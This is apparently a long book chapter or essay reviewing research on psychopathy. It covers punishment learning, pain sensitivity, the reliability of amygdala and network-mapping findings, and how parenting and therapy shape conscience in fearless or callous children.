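People often hesitate when something around them signals danger, even if the signal has nothing to do with what they are doing. If this automatic brake is weak, a person could dislike a punishment, know what causes it and still go ahead. Geurts, von Borries and colleagues (2022), in *Psychopathic tendency in violent offenders is associated with reduced aversive Pavlovian inhibition*, tested the brake in 15 violent offenders with PCL-R scores of at least 26 and 18 healthy men. Each man went through three stages:

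1. He learned by winning and losing money which images to collect and which to leave alone. In some rounds he pressed a button to move towards an image, and in others he pressed it to move away.
2. He lay in a brain scanner while pictures with sounds signalled a pleasant juice, a bitter liquid or nothing. The juice or the bitter liquid followed its cue half the time.
3. He played the first game again, with those pictures filling the background. They had no bearing on which response was right.

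Across all the men, the background that signalled the bitter liquid reduced movements towards the images and increased movements away from them. This effect did not differ significantly between the offenders and the healthy men, but offenders with higher PCL-R scores held back less when the bitter cue was present. The reported statistics imply a correlation of about 0.70, but with only 15 men the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9.

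Geurts and colleagues suggest that, in the offenders, the unpleasant information fails to reach the brain systems that control action, including the caudate. In the healthy men, more caudate activity during the bitter cue was associated with more holding back, but in the offenders it was associated with less. Weak feeling is not a good explanation, because the offenders learned the meaning of the cues about as well as the healthy men, and during learning those with higher PCL-R scores had a stronger amygdala response to the bitter cue than to the neutral one.

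The result therefore supports a weak link between expecting something bad and stopping, which none of the three causes covers. It resembles what the compulsive players did when they understood the pirates and kept clicking, though nobody has tested whether the same people would show both patterns. Newman's theory could also explain the result, because the cue was irrelevant to the game and a man who ignored everything outside his goal would ignore it too.

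Another problem with calling the effect weak inhibition is that higher scorers also tended to press more in front of the bitter cue when pressing moved them away from the image. They may simply have become more active when something unpleasant was on the screen.

### Pain that teaches less

The best support for the first cause comes from experiments with real pain. In 2024 Dimana Atanassova and colleagues used electric shocks to the arm to measure how soon volunteers felt pain and how much they would tolerate. The volunteers then repeatedly chose between two options, and wrong choices cost them money in one part of the experiment and brought a shock in the other. PsyPost's *People with psychopathic traits fail to learn from painful outcomes* reports that those with stronger psychopathic traits were less sensitive to pain and learned less from it. Their lower sensitivity statistically mediated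 the link between psychopathic traits and poor learning.

After a painful outcome, people with stronger psychopathic traits also tended to return to their initial expectations, which the researchers called belief resetting. This did not happen when the punishment was a loss of money.

Resetting can look exactly like low valuation, even in a long experiment. If the typical learner from the first table (α = 0.3, λ = 1) loses half of V between punishments, V reaches 0.30 after the first punishment, 0.41 after the second and 0.44 after the third, and never rises above 0.46. The shock feels as bad to this learner as to anyone else, and the learning rate is normal, but the learner's expectation still levels off at less than half the usual value. Atanassova's results therefore support the first cause together with a separate fault in learning.

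*Exploring when to exploit*, which reported the painful-outcome experiment mentioned in the previous section, gives some reason to take the learning fault seriously. The researchers adjusted the shocks to each participant, which should have reduced the influence of pain sensitivity, but people with stronger affective traits still learned abnormally from the shocks.

In *Pain sensitivity mediates the relationship between empathy for pain and psychopathic traits*, Atanassova, Brazil and colleagues (2025) studied 74 volunteers and linked lower sensitivity to electric shocks with weaker empathy for other people's pain. None of the volunteers had a criminal conviction, so the results may not apply to prisoners with psychopathy. The results also concern only one kind of pain. PsyPost's *People with psychopathic traits feel less pain and assume others do too* reports no association between psychopathic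 traits and sensitivity to cold or pressure.

If people judge others' pain partly by their own, someone who feels little pain would also learn less from a victim's distress. This is close to Blair's account of how callousness develops. But the results for cold and pressure pain make it doubtful that people with psychopathic traits feel less pain in general, so this explanation needs evidence from the kinds of pain children cause each other.

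## How firm the evidence about the amygdala is

Learning experiments measure choices and bodily reactions, so they can show that a signal is weak but not which part of the brain is responsible. Blair suspects the amygdala, and many reviews have treated abnormalities there as well established. The original studies support that view much less consistently than the reviews do.

### The case for the amygdala

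Part of the case is that people with psychopathy resemble people with amygdala damage. The best-studied patient is S.M., the woman mentioned earlier who did not look at the eyes in photographs of faces. Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic disorder, destroyed her amygdala on both sides. In 1995 Antoine Bechara and colleagues showed her coloured slides and sounded a loud horn after some of them. She could say afterwards which colour came before the horn, but she did not sweat more when she saw it. A patient with damage to the hippocampus, which stores memories of facts and events, sweated more at that colour but could not say which one it was.

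The men with psychopathy in Birbaumer's study showed the same gap between knowledge and bodily reaction. The problems with fearful faces and passive avoidance described earlier are further parallels.

Some brain scans also link psychopathy to differences in the amygdala. In 2009 Yaling Yang and colleagues reported that the amygdala was 17–19% smaller in 27 people with psychopathy than in 32 comparison participants. As described earlier, several teams found that the amygdala responds weakly to fearful faces in callous young people. *A view behind the mask of sanity*, a meta-analysis of 28 functional MRI studies by Timm Poeppl and colleagues, found weaker activity in the right amygdala.

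The resemblance is only suggestive, because poor performance on the same task can have different causes. Someone who never looks at a frightened face will fail to react to it, and so will someone whose amygdala does not respond to it. A weak amygdala signal also does not show that a person feels little fear. Marsh discusses a meta-analysis of 91 brain-scanning studies in which the amygdala was the most active region when people perceived fear, but was not preferentially active when they felt it. She suspects this is partly because most of the included studies of felt fear used pictures that were unpleasant but not obviously frightening.

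### What the studies found and what the reviews cited

In *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?* (2021), Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues checked whether reviews reported the evidence accurately. They collected 38 studies that used structural MRI to measure the size and shape of brain regions in adults assessed with the PCL-R or its short version. They counted the statistically significant and nonsignificant comparisons and correlations in these studies, then did the same for the effects cited in 45 reviews of this research.

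| | Results in original studies | Null | Results cited in reviews | Null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All brain regions | 791 | 64.1% | 1,001 | 9.0% |
| Amygdala | 13 | 46% | 116 | 2.6% |

Six of the 13 amygdala results were null. The other seven were four reductions in volume, one enlargement, one difference in shape, and one nonlinear relationship with PCL-R scores. Only three of the 116 findings in the reviews were null.

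The amygdala figures are evidence against the innocent explanation that reviewers left out regions that no theory of psychopathy mentions, because the amygdala is central to the main theories. When Jalava and colleagues excluded studies that had searched the whole brain without a hypothesis, about two thirds of the remaining results were still null. Only one of the 45 reviews reported the null findings in full.

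Reviewers may have looked harder for results that confirmed what they expected. They may also have missed null findings because the original papers rarely mentioned them in the abstract. Jalava and colleagues counted a region as null when a paper named it in the introduction but never reported a result for it. This assumption is reasonable, but it may have raised the null count slightly.

A systematic search of the literature doesn't rule out selective citation, because a reviewer who finds every study may still report only some of the results. *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits*, by Johanson and colleagues, concluded that core psychopathic features appear to go with abnormalities of the limbic system, which includes the amygdala. By Jalava's count, 78 of the 81 structural effects it cited were positive.

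If psychopathy had no relationship to brain structure, about 5% of the original tests would have been significant by chance at the usual threshold, but 36% were. Unreported null findings and flexible analysis could explain some of the excess, but probably not all of it.

### Brain activity

Jalava and colleagues left out functional MRI studies because their tasks differ so much. *How reliable are amygdala findings in psychopathy?* (2022), by Philip Deming, Monika Heilicher and Michael Koenigs, included them in a review of 81 MRI studies of adults and 53 of young people. Most of the studies found no relationship between psychopathy and the amygdala's structure or activity, even in tasks where theory predicts one. Studies with small samples reported reduced activity more often than studies with large ones. When researchers reported reduced amygdala activity, the peak of the difference usually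 lay mainly outside the amygdala.

The most worrying of these results is that small studies found a deficit more often than large ones. Large studies can detect smaller differences, so they should find a real deficit more often. The most likely explanations are chance results and selective publication, but small studies may also have compared more extreme groups, which would make a true difference larger.

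The next review covered the medial frontal cortex, which includes the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region that works with the amygdala in Blair's model. In *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (2024), Deming, Griffiths and colleagues examined 101 studies of adults and found that 85.4% of 1,573 tests were null.

Larger studies found effects in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex somewhat more often. In the smallest third of studies, which averaged 22 participants, 94% of tests of activity in this region were null, compared with 82% in the largest third, which averaged 123. But the extra findings went in both directions. Among the largest studies that tested total psychopathy scores, 25% found weaker activity in people with higher scores and 20% found stronger activity. Those studies used many different tasks, and a region could respond too weakly in one and too strongly in another,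 but that is a less specific claim than Blair's.

Experiments on empathy supported Blair's theory slightly more. Three of the eight that tested total psychopathy scores found weaker ventromedial prefrontal activity in people with higher scores, and none found stronger activity. Two of the three came from Jean Decety's research group, so other laboratories need to repeat the result.

The reviews that question the brain evidence come from overlapping teams. Koenigs and Deming worked on both the 2022 and 2024 reviews, and Jalava and two others from Jalava's team worked on the 2024 one. The teams have published their data or their study-by-study counts, so readers can check them.

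### Why small studies produce this pattern

Suppose that the amygdala really does respond less in people with psychopathy, by 0.3 standard deviations. This is roughly the difference that Berluti's meta-analysis suggested for young people with conduct problems. The table gives the chance that a study comparing two equal groups will find a significant difference, and how large the difference in the study's own data must be to count as significant:

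| People in each group | Chance of a significant result | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.94 |
| 20 | 15% | 0.64 |
| 50 | 32% | 0.40 |
| 100 | 56% | 0.28 |
| 175 | 80% | 0.21 |

With 20 people in each group, about 85% of studies would find no significant difference, even though a real one exists. Nearly all of the other 15% would exaggerate it, because only an observed difference at least twice the true size would reach significance. If journals mainly publish significant results, a small deficit will look large in the literature, then seem to shrink when researchers test bigger groups.

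A null finding in a small study is therefore weak evidence that there is no effect. If two groups of 20 had the same average, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would still run from about −0.64 to +0.64 standard deviations, a range that includes differences of some importance. A long list of such findings does not establish that the amygdala is normal in psychopathy.

Positive results dominate the reviews but not the original studies, which makes a large amygdala abnormality in psychopathy unlikely. A study with 20 people in each group would detect a difference of one standard deviation nearly nine times in ten, so if the amygdala were that abnormal, most of the original studies would have found it.

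Flexible analysis adds false positives because researchers can test the left and right amygdala, several kinds of face and several psychopathy scores. If a team runs ten independent tests and none of the differences is real, it still has a 40% chance of at least one significant result.

A team that examines only the amygdala can use a more lenient statistical threshold than one that searches the whole brain, which has to be strict because it makes thousands of comparisons. When researchers test a single region, they usually choose the amygdala because theory implicates it, so the literature contains many lenient tests of the amygdala and few of neighbouring regions.

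*Functional neural correlates of psychopathy*, a 2020 meta-analysis by Deming and Koenigs, used only whole-brain studies to avoid this problem. It found more amygdala activity in psychopathy overall, and no sign of less activity even in preliminary analyses of tasks involving emotional faces. Poeppl's meta-analysis had found less amygdala activity. The results also differed for the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, higher up in the frontal lobes, where Poeppl's team found weak activity and Deming and Koenigs found strong activity. Because these two careful summaries of much the same literature differ on the direction of an effect, neither is a good basis for a theory.

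### Larger and newer structural studies

Studies with better samples have not yet settled the question about the amygdala. Radecki, Maurer and colleagues (2026), in *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men*, scanned 804 prisoners. The 178 men with PCL-R scores of 30 or more had a larger cortical surface area than the 289 men with scores of 20 or less, although the researchers had expected to find less brain tissue in psychopathy, as earlier meta-analyses had. The men with high scores reported less concern for others, but the researchers found no relationship between cortical structure and self-reported empathy. The study measured only the cortex, so it does not test the amygdala, but it weakens the general expectation that psychopathy involves reduced brain tissue.

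A smaller German study, *Associations of brain structure with psychopathy* (Pieperhoff, Hofhansel and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite overall difference. It compared 39 men with PCL-R scores of at least 20 with 39 men recruited by public advertisement. The first group's brains were 1.45% smaller after adjustment for skull size. The choice of comparison group may explain the disagreement, because Radecki compared prisoners with other prisoners, while the two groups in the German study may have differed in intelligence and drug use as well as psychopathy.

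Among the 39 men, no region's volume was reliably related to Factor 1, the interpersonal and affective traits. Men with higher Factor 1 scores tended to have larger amygdalae, the opposite of what Blair's account predicts. Men with higher scores on Factor 2, the impulsive and antisocial traits, tended to have smaller volumes in parts of the thalamus and brainstem, and this result remained significant after correction for the number of regions tested. With such a small sample, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship between volume and callousness.

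The best recent support for an amygdala abnormality comes from a study of 413 adolescent boys in custody, *Source-based morphometry analyses yield associations between large-scale structural brain networks* (Maurer, Allen and colleagues, 2026). The study used a statistical method that groups brain regions whose volumes vary together across the boys. Boys with high psychopathy scores had less grey matter in groups of regions that included the amygdala, the insula and the orbitofrontal cortex.

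The sample is large for this field, but the method measures a whole group of regions at once, so the amygdala may account for much of the difference or hardly any of it. In earlier papers, the team reported reduced grey matter in 191 incarcerated boys. The new sample overlaps with that one, so this is only partly a replication.

### Do the scattered findings belong to one network?

Researchers who believe in a biological basis for psychopathy have a reply to the inconsistency. Faults at different stations can all delay trains on the same line, and abnormalities in different places might likewise disturb a single brain network. Dugré and De Brito (2025), in *Mapping the psychopathic brain*, tested this idea with a method called network mapping:

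1. They took the locations where each functional MRI study had reported a difference and drew a small sphere around each one.
2. Using scans of 1,000 healthy people at rest, they found which other parts of the brain tended to become more or less active together with those spheres. This gave one connection map per study.
3. They laid the maps on top of one another and looked for regions that many of them shared.

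Dugré and De Brito first analysed 23 studies. No more than two had reported a difference in the same spot, but the connection maps of 20 studies overlapped in some regions. The main hubs of this network included the anterior cingulate cortex, the front of the insula, the thalamus and the cerebellum, but not the amygdala. Even if the network is real, it therefore gives little support to a theory that puts the amygdala at the centre. Dugré and De Brito later enlarged the analysis to 27 samples comparing 609 people with psychopathy and 699 others, and added 19 samples in which researchers had related brain activity to psychopathy scores.

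The method also uses connections measured in healthy people, not in people with psychopathy, to trace where the reported locations connect. In *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) argue that the result is nearly the same whatever locations one starts from.

They reduce the method to matrix algebra. Let C be a table of how strongly every brain region's activity correlates with every other's in healthy people, and let M be a table of which regions each study or patient implicates. The final map is the sum of the rows of M × C, which amounts to picking some rows of C and adding them up. If those rows come from all over the brain, the total mostly reflects how well connected each region is in general.

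Suppose a brain has one hub and ten ordinary regions. The hub correlates 0.6 with each ordinary region, ordinary regions correlate 0.1 with one another, and every region correlates 1 with itself. Five studies each report a different ordinary region. Adding those five regions' rows of the correlation matrix gives 3.0 for the hub, 1.4 for each reported region and 0.5 for each of the rest. The hub has the highest total whichever five ordinary regions the studies report, even if they pick them at random.

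Much the same happens with real data. Van den Heuvel and colleagues took a published network for disorders in which patients lose the sense of controlling their own actions and replaced the patients' lesions with random locations 1,000 times. The resulting maps typically correlated 0.84 with the original. Published networks for addiction, migraine and stuttering also closely resembled one another. They shared regions including the insula, anterior cingulate, thalamus and cerebellum, which are largely the hubs of the supposed psychopathy network.

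Dugré and De Brito also cited as evidence a correlation of 0.50 between their map and a network for brain injuries that lead to antisocial behaviour. But other researchers had made that network by the same method, so some agreement was to be expected.

Users of network mapping dispute the criticism. The Transmitter's *Overdue debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* reports that Siddiqi and colleagues say they allowed for the overlap by testing whether their maps were specific to one condition. Van den Heuvel's team replies that the usual specificity test largely repeats the information in the earlier steps. The team also found that 70 of 78 published maps did not differ significantly from maps of random lesions. In The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, the neurologist Michael Fox says the most important test is whether the maps help patients. Success in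 treatment may support particular targets for brain stimulation, but it cannot support a psychopathy network that nobody has used in treatment.

Scattered findings may still have a common cause, but network mapping provides very little evidence that they do. *Mapping the Structural Brain Network of Psychopathy*, a 2025 preprint, applies a similar approach to brain structure after finding only weak agreement on location across 20 samples, and it will need to rule out the same problem.

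### Larsen's wider critique

Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, a philosopher at the University of Toronto who worked on both the 2021 and 2024 reviews, draws a more radical conclusion in his book *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025). He argues that research has failed to confirm the idea of a psychopathic brain, along with other popular beliefs about psychopathy, including that people with the diagnosis cannot feel empathy, are exceptionally dangerous and do not respond to treatment.

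His concern is partly practical. Nautilus' *What We Still Get Wrong About Psychopaths* reports that a United States court first heard MRI research on psychopathy in 2009, in the murder case of Brian Dugan. Fifteen of the reviews that Jalava's team examined recommended using the brain findings in criminal justice, for example to judge responsibility or predict crime. All 15 concluded that psychopathy has a neurobiological basis, and only about 5% of the effects they cited were null. It would be wrong to lengthen or shorten anyone's sentence on that evidence.

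Jalava and colleagues add that some researchers reason circularly when they cite brain abnormalities as proof that psychopathy is a real disorder. If the label covers several kinds of people, such as the calm primary type and the anxious secondary type, researchers should not expect them all to share one abnormality.

Larsen is right that the imaging evidence does not justify calling psychopathy a brain disorder, but his broader scepticism goes further than the behavioural evidence allows. The meta-analyses of threat reactions and attention found modest deficits. Those findings do not depend on where in the brain the fault lies, and psychologists can study why someone learns poorly from punishment without knowing which cells are responsible.

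Deming suggests in PsyPost's *What if psychopathic behavior stems from a surprisingly basic physical glitch?* that the root of psychopathy may instead lie in how the brain regulates the heart, lungs and other organs to meet the demands of a situation. This could explain why some offenders do not sweat even when they know a shock is coming. But the prisoners in the Wisconsin fear-conditioning experiment did sweat, so the same mixed evidence is a problem for both his proposal and the theories it would replace.

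### S.M. is not a psychopath

Patients with amygdala damage offer a more direct test than brain scans. If a faulty amygdala causes psychopathy, someone with no amygdala should be callous, but S.M., a patient who has none, is not callous.

She is unafraid of most dangers. Justin Feinstein and colleagues reported in 2011 that she showed no fear when they took her to a shop selling snakes and spiders and to a haunted house, or when they showed her frightening films. She had also shown little fear when people threatened her with a knife and a gun. Yet she has been the victim of crimes rather than the perpetrator. Two psychologists who interviewed her without knowing about her condition saw a resilient woman who had coped well with a hard life.

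S.M. can feel fear in some circumstances. In 2013 Feinstein's team asked her and two other patients with amygdala damage to breathe air rich in carbon dioxide, which feels like suffocating, and all three panicked. The amygdala seems to matter for fear of external threats, but it is not the source of all fear.

S.M.'s case rules out the simplest version of Blair's theory, in which losing the amygdala is enough to make someone callous. It is weaker evidence against the claim that a faulty amygdala raises the risk of callousness, just as one healthy smoker would not refute the link between smoking and lung cancer. Urbach-Wiethe disease is too rare for researchers to detect a moderate increase in callousness among patients.

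Blair's defenders can also point to when S.M.'s amygdala was damaged. She remembers being terrified as a child when a large dog cornered her, so her amygdala probably still worked then. She may have learned from other children's distress in her early years and retained what she learned, whereas a child whose amygdala works poorly from birth would never learn it.

In Blair's model, however, a person still needs the amygdala after learning the lesson, and animals that lose it after fear conditioning also lose the learned fear. If moral learning works the same way, S.M. should have stopped finding harmful acts repellent when the disease destroyed her amygdala. The reply therefore works only if the prefrontal cortex or some other region eventually stores the aversion by itself, which is possible but not part of Blair's model.

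Studies of early damage could test the reply, but the evidence is thin. In 2001 Prather and colleagues described monkeys that had lost their amygdalae to surgery at two weeks of age. They were less afraid than normal monkeys of unfamiliar objects, including toy snakes, but more afraid of other monkeys. They did not become bold and aggressive, which one might expect if the amygdala were the main brake on violence. However, we can infer little from a monkey's fear of other monkeys about whether a child with similar damage would come to care about a victim's tears.

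### Different parts of the amygdala

Caroline Moul, Simon Killcross and Mark Dadds offered another reply in 2012. They argued that it makes no sense to call the whole amygdala underactive, because it is a cluster of smaller structures. They concentrated on two parts. The basolateral amygdala receives sensory information and helps people learn and update the value of a particular cue or action. The central amygdala helps to trigger automatic reactions, such as a faster heartbeat, and to draw attention to something important.

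In their model, the basolateral amygdala is underactive in psychopathy, while the central amygdala is normal or overactive. A person with this imbalance would be bad at updating the value of an action, and therefore at passive avoidance and reversal learning, but could still react to events in a general way. The model also includes a role for attention, so it could accommodate some of the findings that favour Newman's account.

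S.M. lost both parts, so on this view we can learn little about psychopathy from her case. The model would also explain the inconsistent scans. If activity is 0.5 standard deviations too low in one part and 0.5 too high in the other, a measurement that averages them equally will find no difference. Most studies cannot separate the two, because the amygdala is small and researchers usually blur their images slightly to reduce noise. *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy* notes that in several studies the relationship with psychopathy varied between parts of the amygdala.

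Some patients in South Africa provide a natural test of the model, because Urbach-Wiethe disease destroyed the basolateral part of their amygdalae but left the central part working. If the model were right, these patients might resemble people with psychopathy. David Terburg and colleagues reported in 2012 that the patients were unusually alert to fearful faces. In 2013, Jack van Honk and colleagues found that such patients entrusted nearly twice as much money to strangers in an investment game as healthy people did, although they did not expect more in return.

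Only a few patients took part, and a destroyed region may affect the rest of the brain differently from an underactive one. Still, the patients' heightened sensitivity to fear and generosity towards strangers are close to the opposite of psychopathy. Their results are harder to explain under the model than S.M.'s, because their damage is in the part of the amygdala that, according to the model, is responsible for psychopathy.

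The subregion model describes the anatomy more realistically than a theory that treats the amygdala as one underactive unit, but it is harder to refute. It is compatible with weak, strong or normal activity in the amygdala as a whole, depending on which subregion contributes most to the measurement. A fair test would require publishing a prediction for each subregion, then scanning a few hundred people at a resolution fine enough to distinguish the subregions.

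## How conscience is taught when punishment works poorly

Parents can change how they teach a child right from wrong, even though they cannot repair the child's amygdala. In Blair's theory, children learn mainly from the distress of victims. They ordinarily also learn from a parent's disapproval and praise, and from the pleasure of getting on with somebody. The psychologist Grazyna Kochanska, at the University of Iowa, has studied whether one of these signals can substitute for another.

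### Fearful and fearless toddlers

Kochanska (1995), in *Children's Temperament, Mothers' Discipline, and Security of Attachment*, observed 103 toddlers aged 26 to 41 months with their mothers. Among the more fearful toddlers, those whose mothers disciplined them gently, with little use of power, had adopted their mothers' rules most fully. Among the fearless toddlers, gentle discipline mattered less, and a secure attachment to the mother predicted rule-keeping instead.

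*Multiple Pathways to Conscience for Children With Different Temperaments* (Kochanska, 1997) followed up 99 of the children at age four and 90 at age five. Gentle discipline in toddlerhood predicted conscience at age four in the fearful children, while a secure, responsive relationship predicted it at both ages in the fearless ones.

Her tests of conscience gave children a chance to cheat. Bower (1997), in *Conscience grows on temperamental ground*, describes one in which a child spent three minutes alone, trying to guess which animals lay hidden under pieces of cloth. The rules allowed touching with one finger but not peeking, so an honest win was very unlikely. The children also answered questions about moral dilemmas, such as whether to help a bully's victim.

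Guilt is harder to provoke in a laboratory. Kochanska and Aksan (2006), in *Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation*, explain how their team did it:

1. The experimenter shows the child an object that she says is special to her, and the child promises to be careful with it.
2. The child picks it up and it falls apart, because the team has rigged it.
3. The experimenter expresses mild regret and waits for a minute. Observers score whether the child looks away, tenses up, confesses or apologises.
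4. After some questions she leaves the room, returns with an intact copy and reassures the child.

Fearful toddlers showed more guilt, which supports Lykken's view that fear helps to build a conscience. Children whose mothers relied on force and threats showed less guilt, even after the researchers controlled for temperament and earlier guilt. This suggests that frightening a child more is a poor way to make up for a lack of fearfulness.

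Kochanska explains the two routes by how upset a child becomes when told off. A mild rebuke makes a fearful child uneasy enough to remember the misdeed, but hardly bothers a fearless one. If his mother raises the pressure until he reacts, he is likely to be angry and to blame her rather than himself. A fearless child therefore needs another motive. If he enjoys his mother's company, he may want to cooperate and take on her rules willingly. In line with this, Kochanska and Aksan report that a warm relationship in the first two years predicted how much children enjoyed being with their mothers in the third year, which predicted moral conduct at about age five.

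Her group more recently studied 200 families, measuring children's fear at 16 months by having an experimenter put on strange masks. At four and a half, the children spent time alone with attractive toys that a parent had forbidden them to touch, and played the guessing game. Among fearless children, a one standard deviation warmer relationship with the mother was associated with roughly half a standard deviation less rule-breaking. Among fearful children, warmth made no clear difference. Fearless children with warm relationships broke fewer rules than fearful children, so for this outcome affection seems to have fully made up for the missing fear.

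The pattern has held up fairly well, though with gaps. Kochanska, Aksan and Joy (2007), in *Children's Fearfulness as a Moderator of Parenting in Early Socialization*, found it again in two samples of about 100 families each, but only for mothers and only with measures from the second year of life. The age limit is odd because the toddlers in the original study were older. Kochanska and Aksan describe another replication that used skin conductance instead of behaviour to identify the fearless children. In *Psychopathic Traits in Childhood*, a study from outside Kochanska's group, parental warmth predicted conscience a year later, and conscience then predicted lower psychopathic traits. Warmth seemed to matter more for fearless children, but the difference was only marginally significant.

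None of these studies assigned children to warm or cold mothers, so the children may partly have influenced how their mothers treated them. *Fearlessness as an Underlying Mechanism Leading to Conduct Problems* reports that fearless children tend to receive less warmth and more punishment, perhaps because their parents resort to harsher methods to get a reaction. Mothers also share genes with their children, which could explain some of the association. Most of the children were developing normally, and the closest evidence on callous children comes from a later study by Kochanska's group, summarised in *Annual Research Review*. In that study, a warm, responsive relationship with the mother predicted fewer later conduct problems in young children with high callous-unemotional traits, but not in those with lower ones.

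### Time-out and rewards

Treatment trials can test cause and effect, because therapists change what parents do. Parent training is the standard treatment for young children with conduct problems. It teaches parents to praise and reward good behaviour and to respond to bad behaviour with time-out, a few minutes in a dull spot away from toys and attention.

In 2005 David Hawes and Mark Dadds reported that boys with callous-unemotional traits responded less to time-out than other boys with conduct problems. But parents rated the reward-based part of the programme equally effective whatever the child's level of these traits, according to Fleming, Neo and colleagues (2022) in *Parent Training Adapted to the Needs of Children With Callous–Unemotional Traits*.

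Lykken's low-fear theory predicts this result. The result fits less well with Blair's model, which also predicts weak learning from reward. It also fits less well with Newman's attention account, since time-out forces a pause after misbehaviour, and such pauses helped prisoners in his card game. But a child in time-out may spend the pause thinking about something else, and parents who expect time-out to fail may use it less consistently. Parents' ratings cannot distinguish between these explanations.

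Callous traits can change. *Possible Interventions for Preventing the Development of Psychopathic Traits among Children* describes a randomised trial of parent training at home with 66 families of children aged four to nine. Psychopathy scores in the trained group fell by 0.95 standard deviations and were still 0.89 lower after 20 months. Children whose mothers became less harsh and more consistent improved more. But these drops are measured against the children's own earlier scores, and families tend to seek help when problems are at their worst, so some of the improvement would probably have happened without the training.

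### Parent-child interaction therapy

Fleming and colleagues tested a version of parent-child interaction therapy adapted to address what callous children seem to lack. In the standard therapy, a therapist watches through a one-way mirror and coaches the parent through an earpiece. The parent first practises following the child's lead in play, then learns a calm, predictable time-out routine. In the adapted version, therapists also coach parents to be openly affectionate, children earn tokens for obeying and for being kind, and seven extra sessions teach children to recognise distress and respond helpfully.

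The trial randomly assigned 43 families to one of two versions of the treatment. Each family had a child aged three to seven with serious conduct problems and high callous-unemotional traits. Both versions improved conduct about equally during treatment. Over the next three months, the children who had received the standard version got worse again while the others kept their gains, but the difference was significant on only one of five measures of conduct.

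The table gives the share of children completing treatment whose scores improved by more than measurement error could explain:

| Parents' rating | Standard, end of treatment | Standard, 3 months later | Adapted, end of treatment | Adapted, 3 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of conduct problems | 87% | 71% | 88% | 88% |
| Callous-unemotional traits | 27% | 27% | 40% | 29% |
| Sharing others' feelings | 13% | 19% | 6% | 7% |

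The 6% and 7% in the last row each represent one child. After a treatment with seven sessions on other people's distress, most of the children behaved much better, but nearly every child's empathy stayed about the same, at least as parents saw it. By chance, the adapted group started with considerably higher empathy scores, which left less room to improve, but empathy barely changed in the standard group either. *Treatment Outcomes of Children with Primary Versus Secondary Callous-Unemotional Traits*, a later analysis of the adapted therapy, also found no improvement in the sharing of others' feelings, although callous-unemotional traits improved.

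The therapy seems to improve the relationship that Kochanska considers important. Kaouar, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sync*, filmed parents and children playing and tidying up, and rated how well they cooperated and how much they enjoyed each other's company. Most of these ratings rose during treatment. Three months later, mothers had easier, more connected conversations with children of the primary, low-anxiety type than with those of the anxious secondary type. This difference is consistent with the idea that fearless children gain most from a good relationship, but the study had no untreated group.

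Two trials led by Dadds, both summarised by Fleming and colleagues, tested parts of the approach separately. In 2012 his team added training in recognising emotions to ordinary parent training for 195 children aged 6 to 16. The addition improved empathy and conduct among those high in callous-unemotional traits, but gains in recognising emotions or sharing feelings did not explain the better conduct. In 2019 the team trained parents of 40 callous children to encourage mutual eye contact. Parents became warmer, but the children's conduct and callousness improved no more than in a comparison group whose parents had practised child-led play. Such play also makes parents warmer, so this trial is weak evidence that warmth doesn't help and somewhat stronger evidence that eye contact adds no particular benefit.

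### Older and more dangerous boys

Changes in callousness seem less lasting in adolescence. *Identification of treatment elements for adolescents with callous unemotional traits* describes a trial of multisystemic therapy, in which therapists work with a young person's family, school and friends. By the end of treatment, parents' ratings of callous-unemotional traits had fallen 0.37 standard deviations more with this therapy than with usual services. At the one-year follow-up, the difference was 0.06 standard deviations.

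The Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center in Wisconsin takes boys that ordinary juvenile institutions could not manage. Staff rate each boy's behaviour daily, and good ratings earn privileges the next day, so a boy who has seriously misbehaved can start earning again almost at once. In 2006 Michael Caldwell and colleagues compared 141 boys with high psychopathy scores, of whom 56 had received the programme and 85 the usual treatment in juvenile prisons. Over a two-year follow-up, the boys who had received the usual treatment were more than twice as likely to commit a violent offence in the community.

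That is a large difference in a group many clinicians had considered untreatable. But the boys were not randomly assigned, and staff may have kept the ones who were responding. The researchers adjusted statistically for how boys ended up in each group and still found that serious offending was lower after Mendota, though they could adjust only for recorded differences. Mendota also provided intensive therapy, so the rewards may explain only part of the difference. Arrest records also don't show why a young man has stopped attacking people.

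### Do brain responses predict who improves?

If weak responses to punishment make treatment fail, a brain scan beforehand might identify the boys who need a different approach. In *Boys with conduct problems and callous-unemotional traits*, Byrd, Hawes and colleagues (2017) looked for a link between brain responses to punishment and treatment outcome. They scanned 37 boys aged 8 to 11 with conduct problems, 13 of them high in callous-unemotional traits, and 27 healthy boys. The boys guessed whether a hidden card was above or below five, winning up to $2 or losing up to $1.

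The boys with conduct problems had weaker amygdala responses to losses, whether or not they were callous. The researchers then randomly assigned these boys to usual services or to a programme that taught them self-control and taught their parents to reward and punish consistently. Conduct improved only in the programme group, but the earlier brain responses did not predict who improved.

The team rightly called this analysis exploratory. It included only 34 boys, and in a group that size even a simple correlation must exceed about 0.34 to be significant. As in the incentive task described earlier, the outcome of each guess was also fixed in advance, so the boys had nothing to learn from losing. This evidence does not yet justify choosing a child's treatment from a scan of this kind.

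### Concern for others or better conduct?

Suppose a boy could take a toy that a girl is about to play with, and she would cry. Three different motives might stop him, and they lead to different behaviour when circumstances change:

| What holds the boy back | Adult watching and giving tokens | Alone, after his mother has forbidden it | Alone, with no rule about the toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards from adults | Leaves it | Takes it | Takes it |
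| Loyalty to his mother's rules | Leaves it | Leaves it | Takes it |
| Concern for the girl | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |

Parents' ratings of conduct come mostly from situations like those in the first column, where all three boys look the same. Kochanska's tests belong mainly in the second column. They are good evidence that a fearless child can acquire rules that work without supervision, which is more than we would expect from tokens alone, but weaker evidence of concern for others, because peeking under a cloth hurts nobody. Her guilt task is a better test of concern because the broken object matters to someone, but the child has also promised to be careful and may be upset about getting into trouble. Kochanska and Aksan found that guilt and unsupervised conduct were only moderately related, so improving one does not guarantee improving the other.

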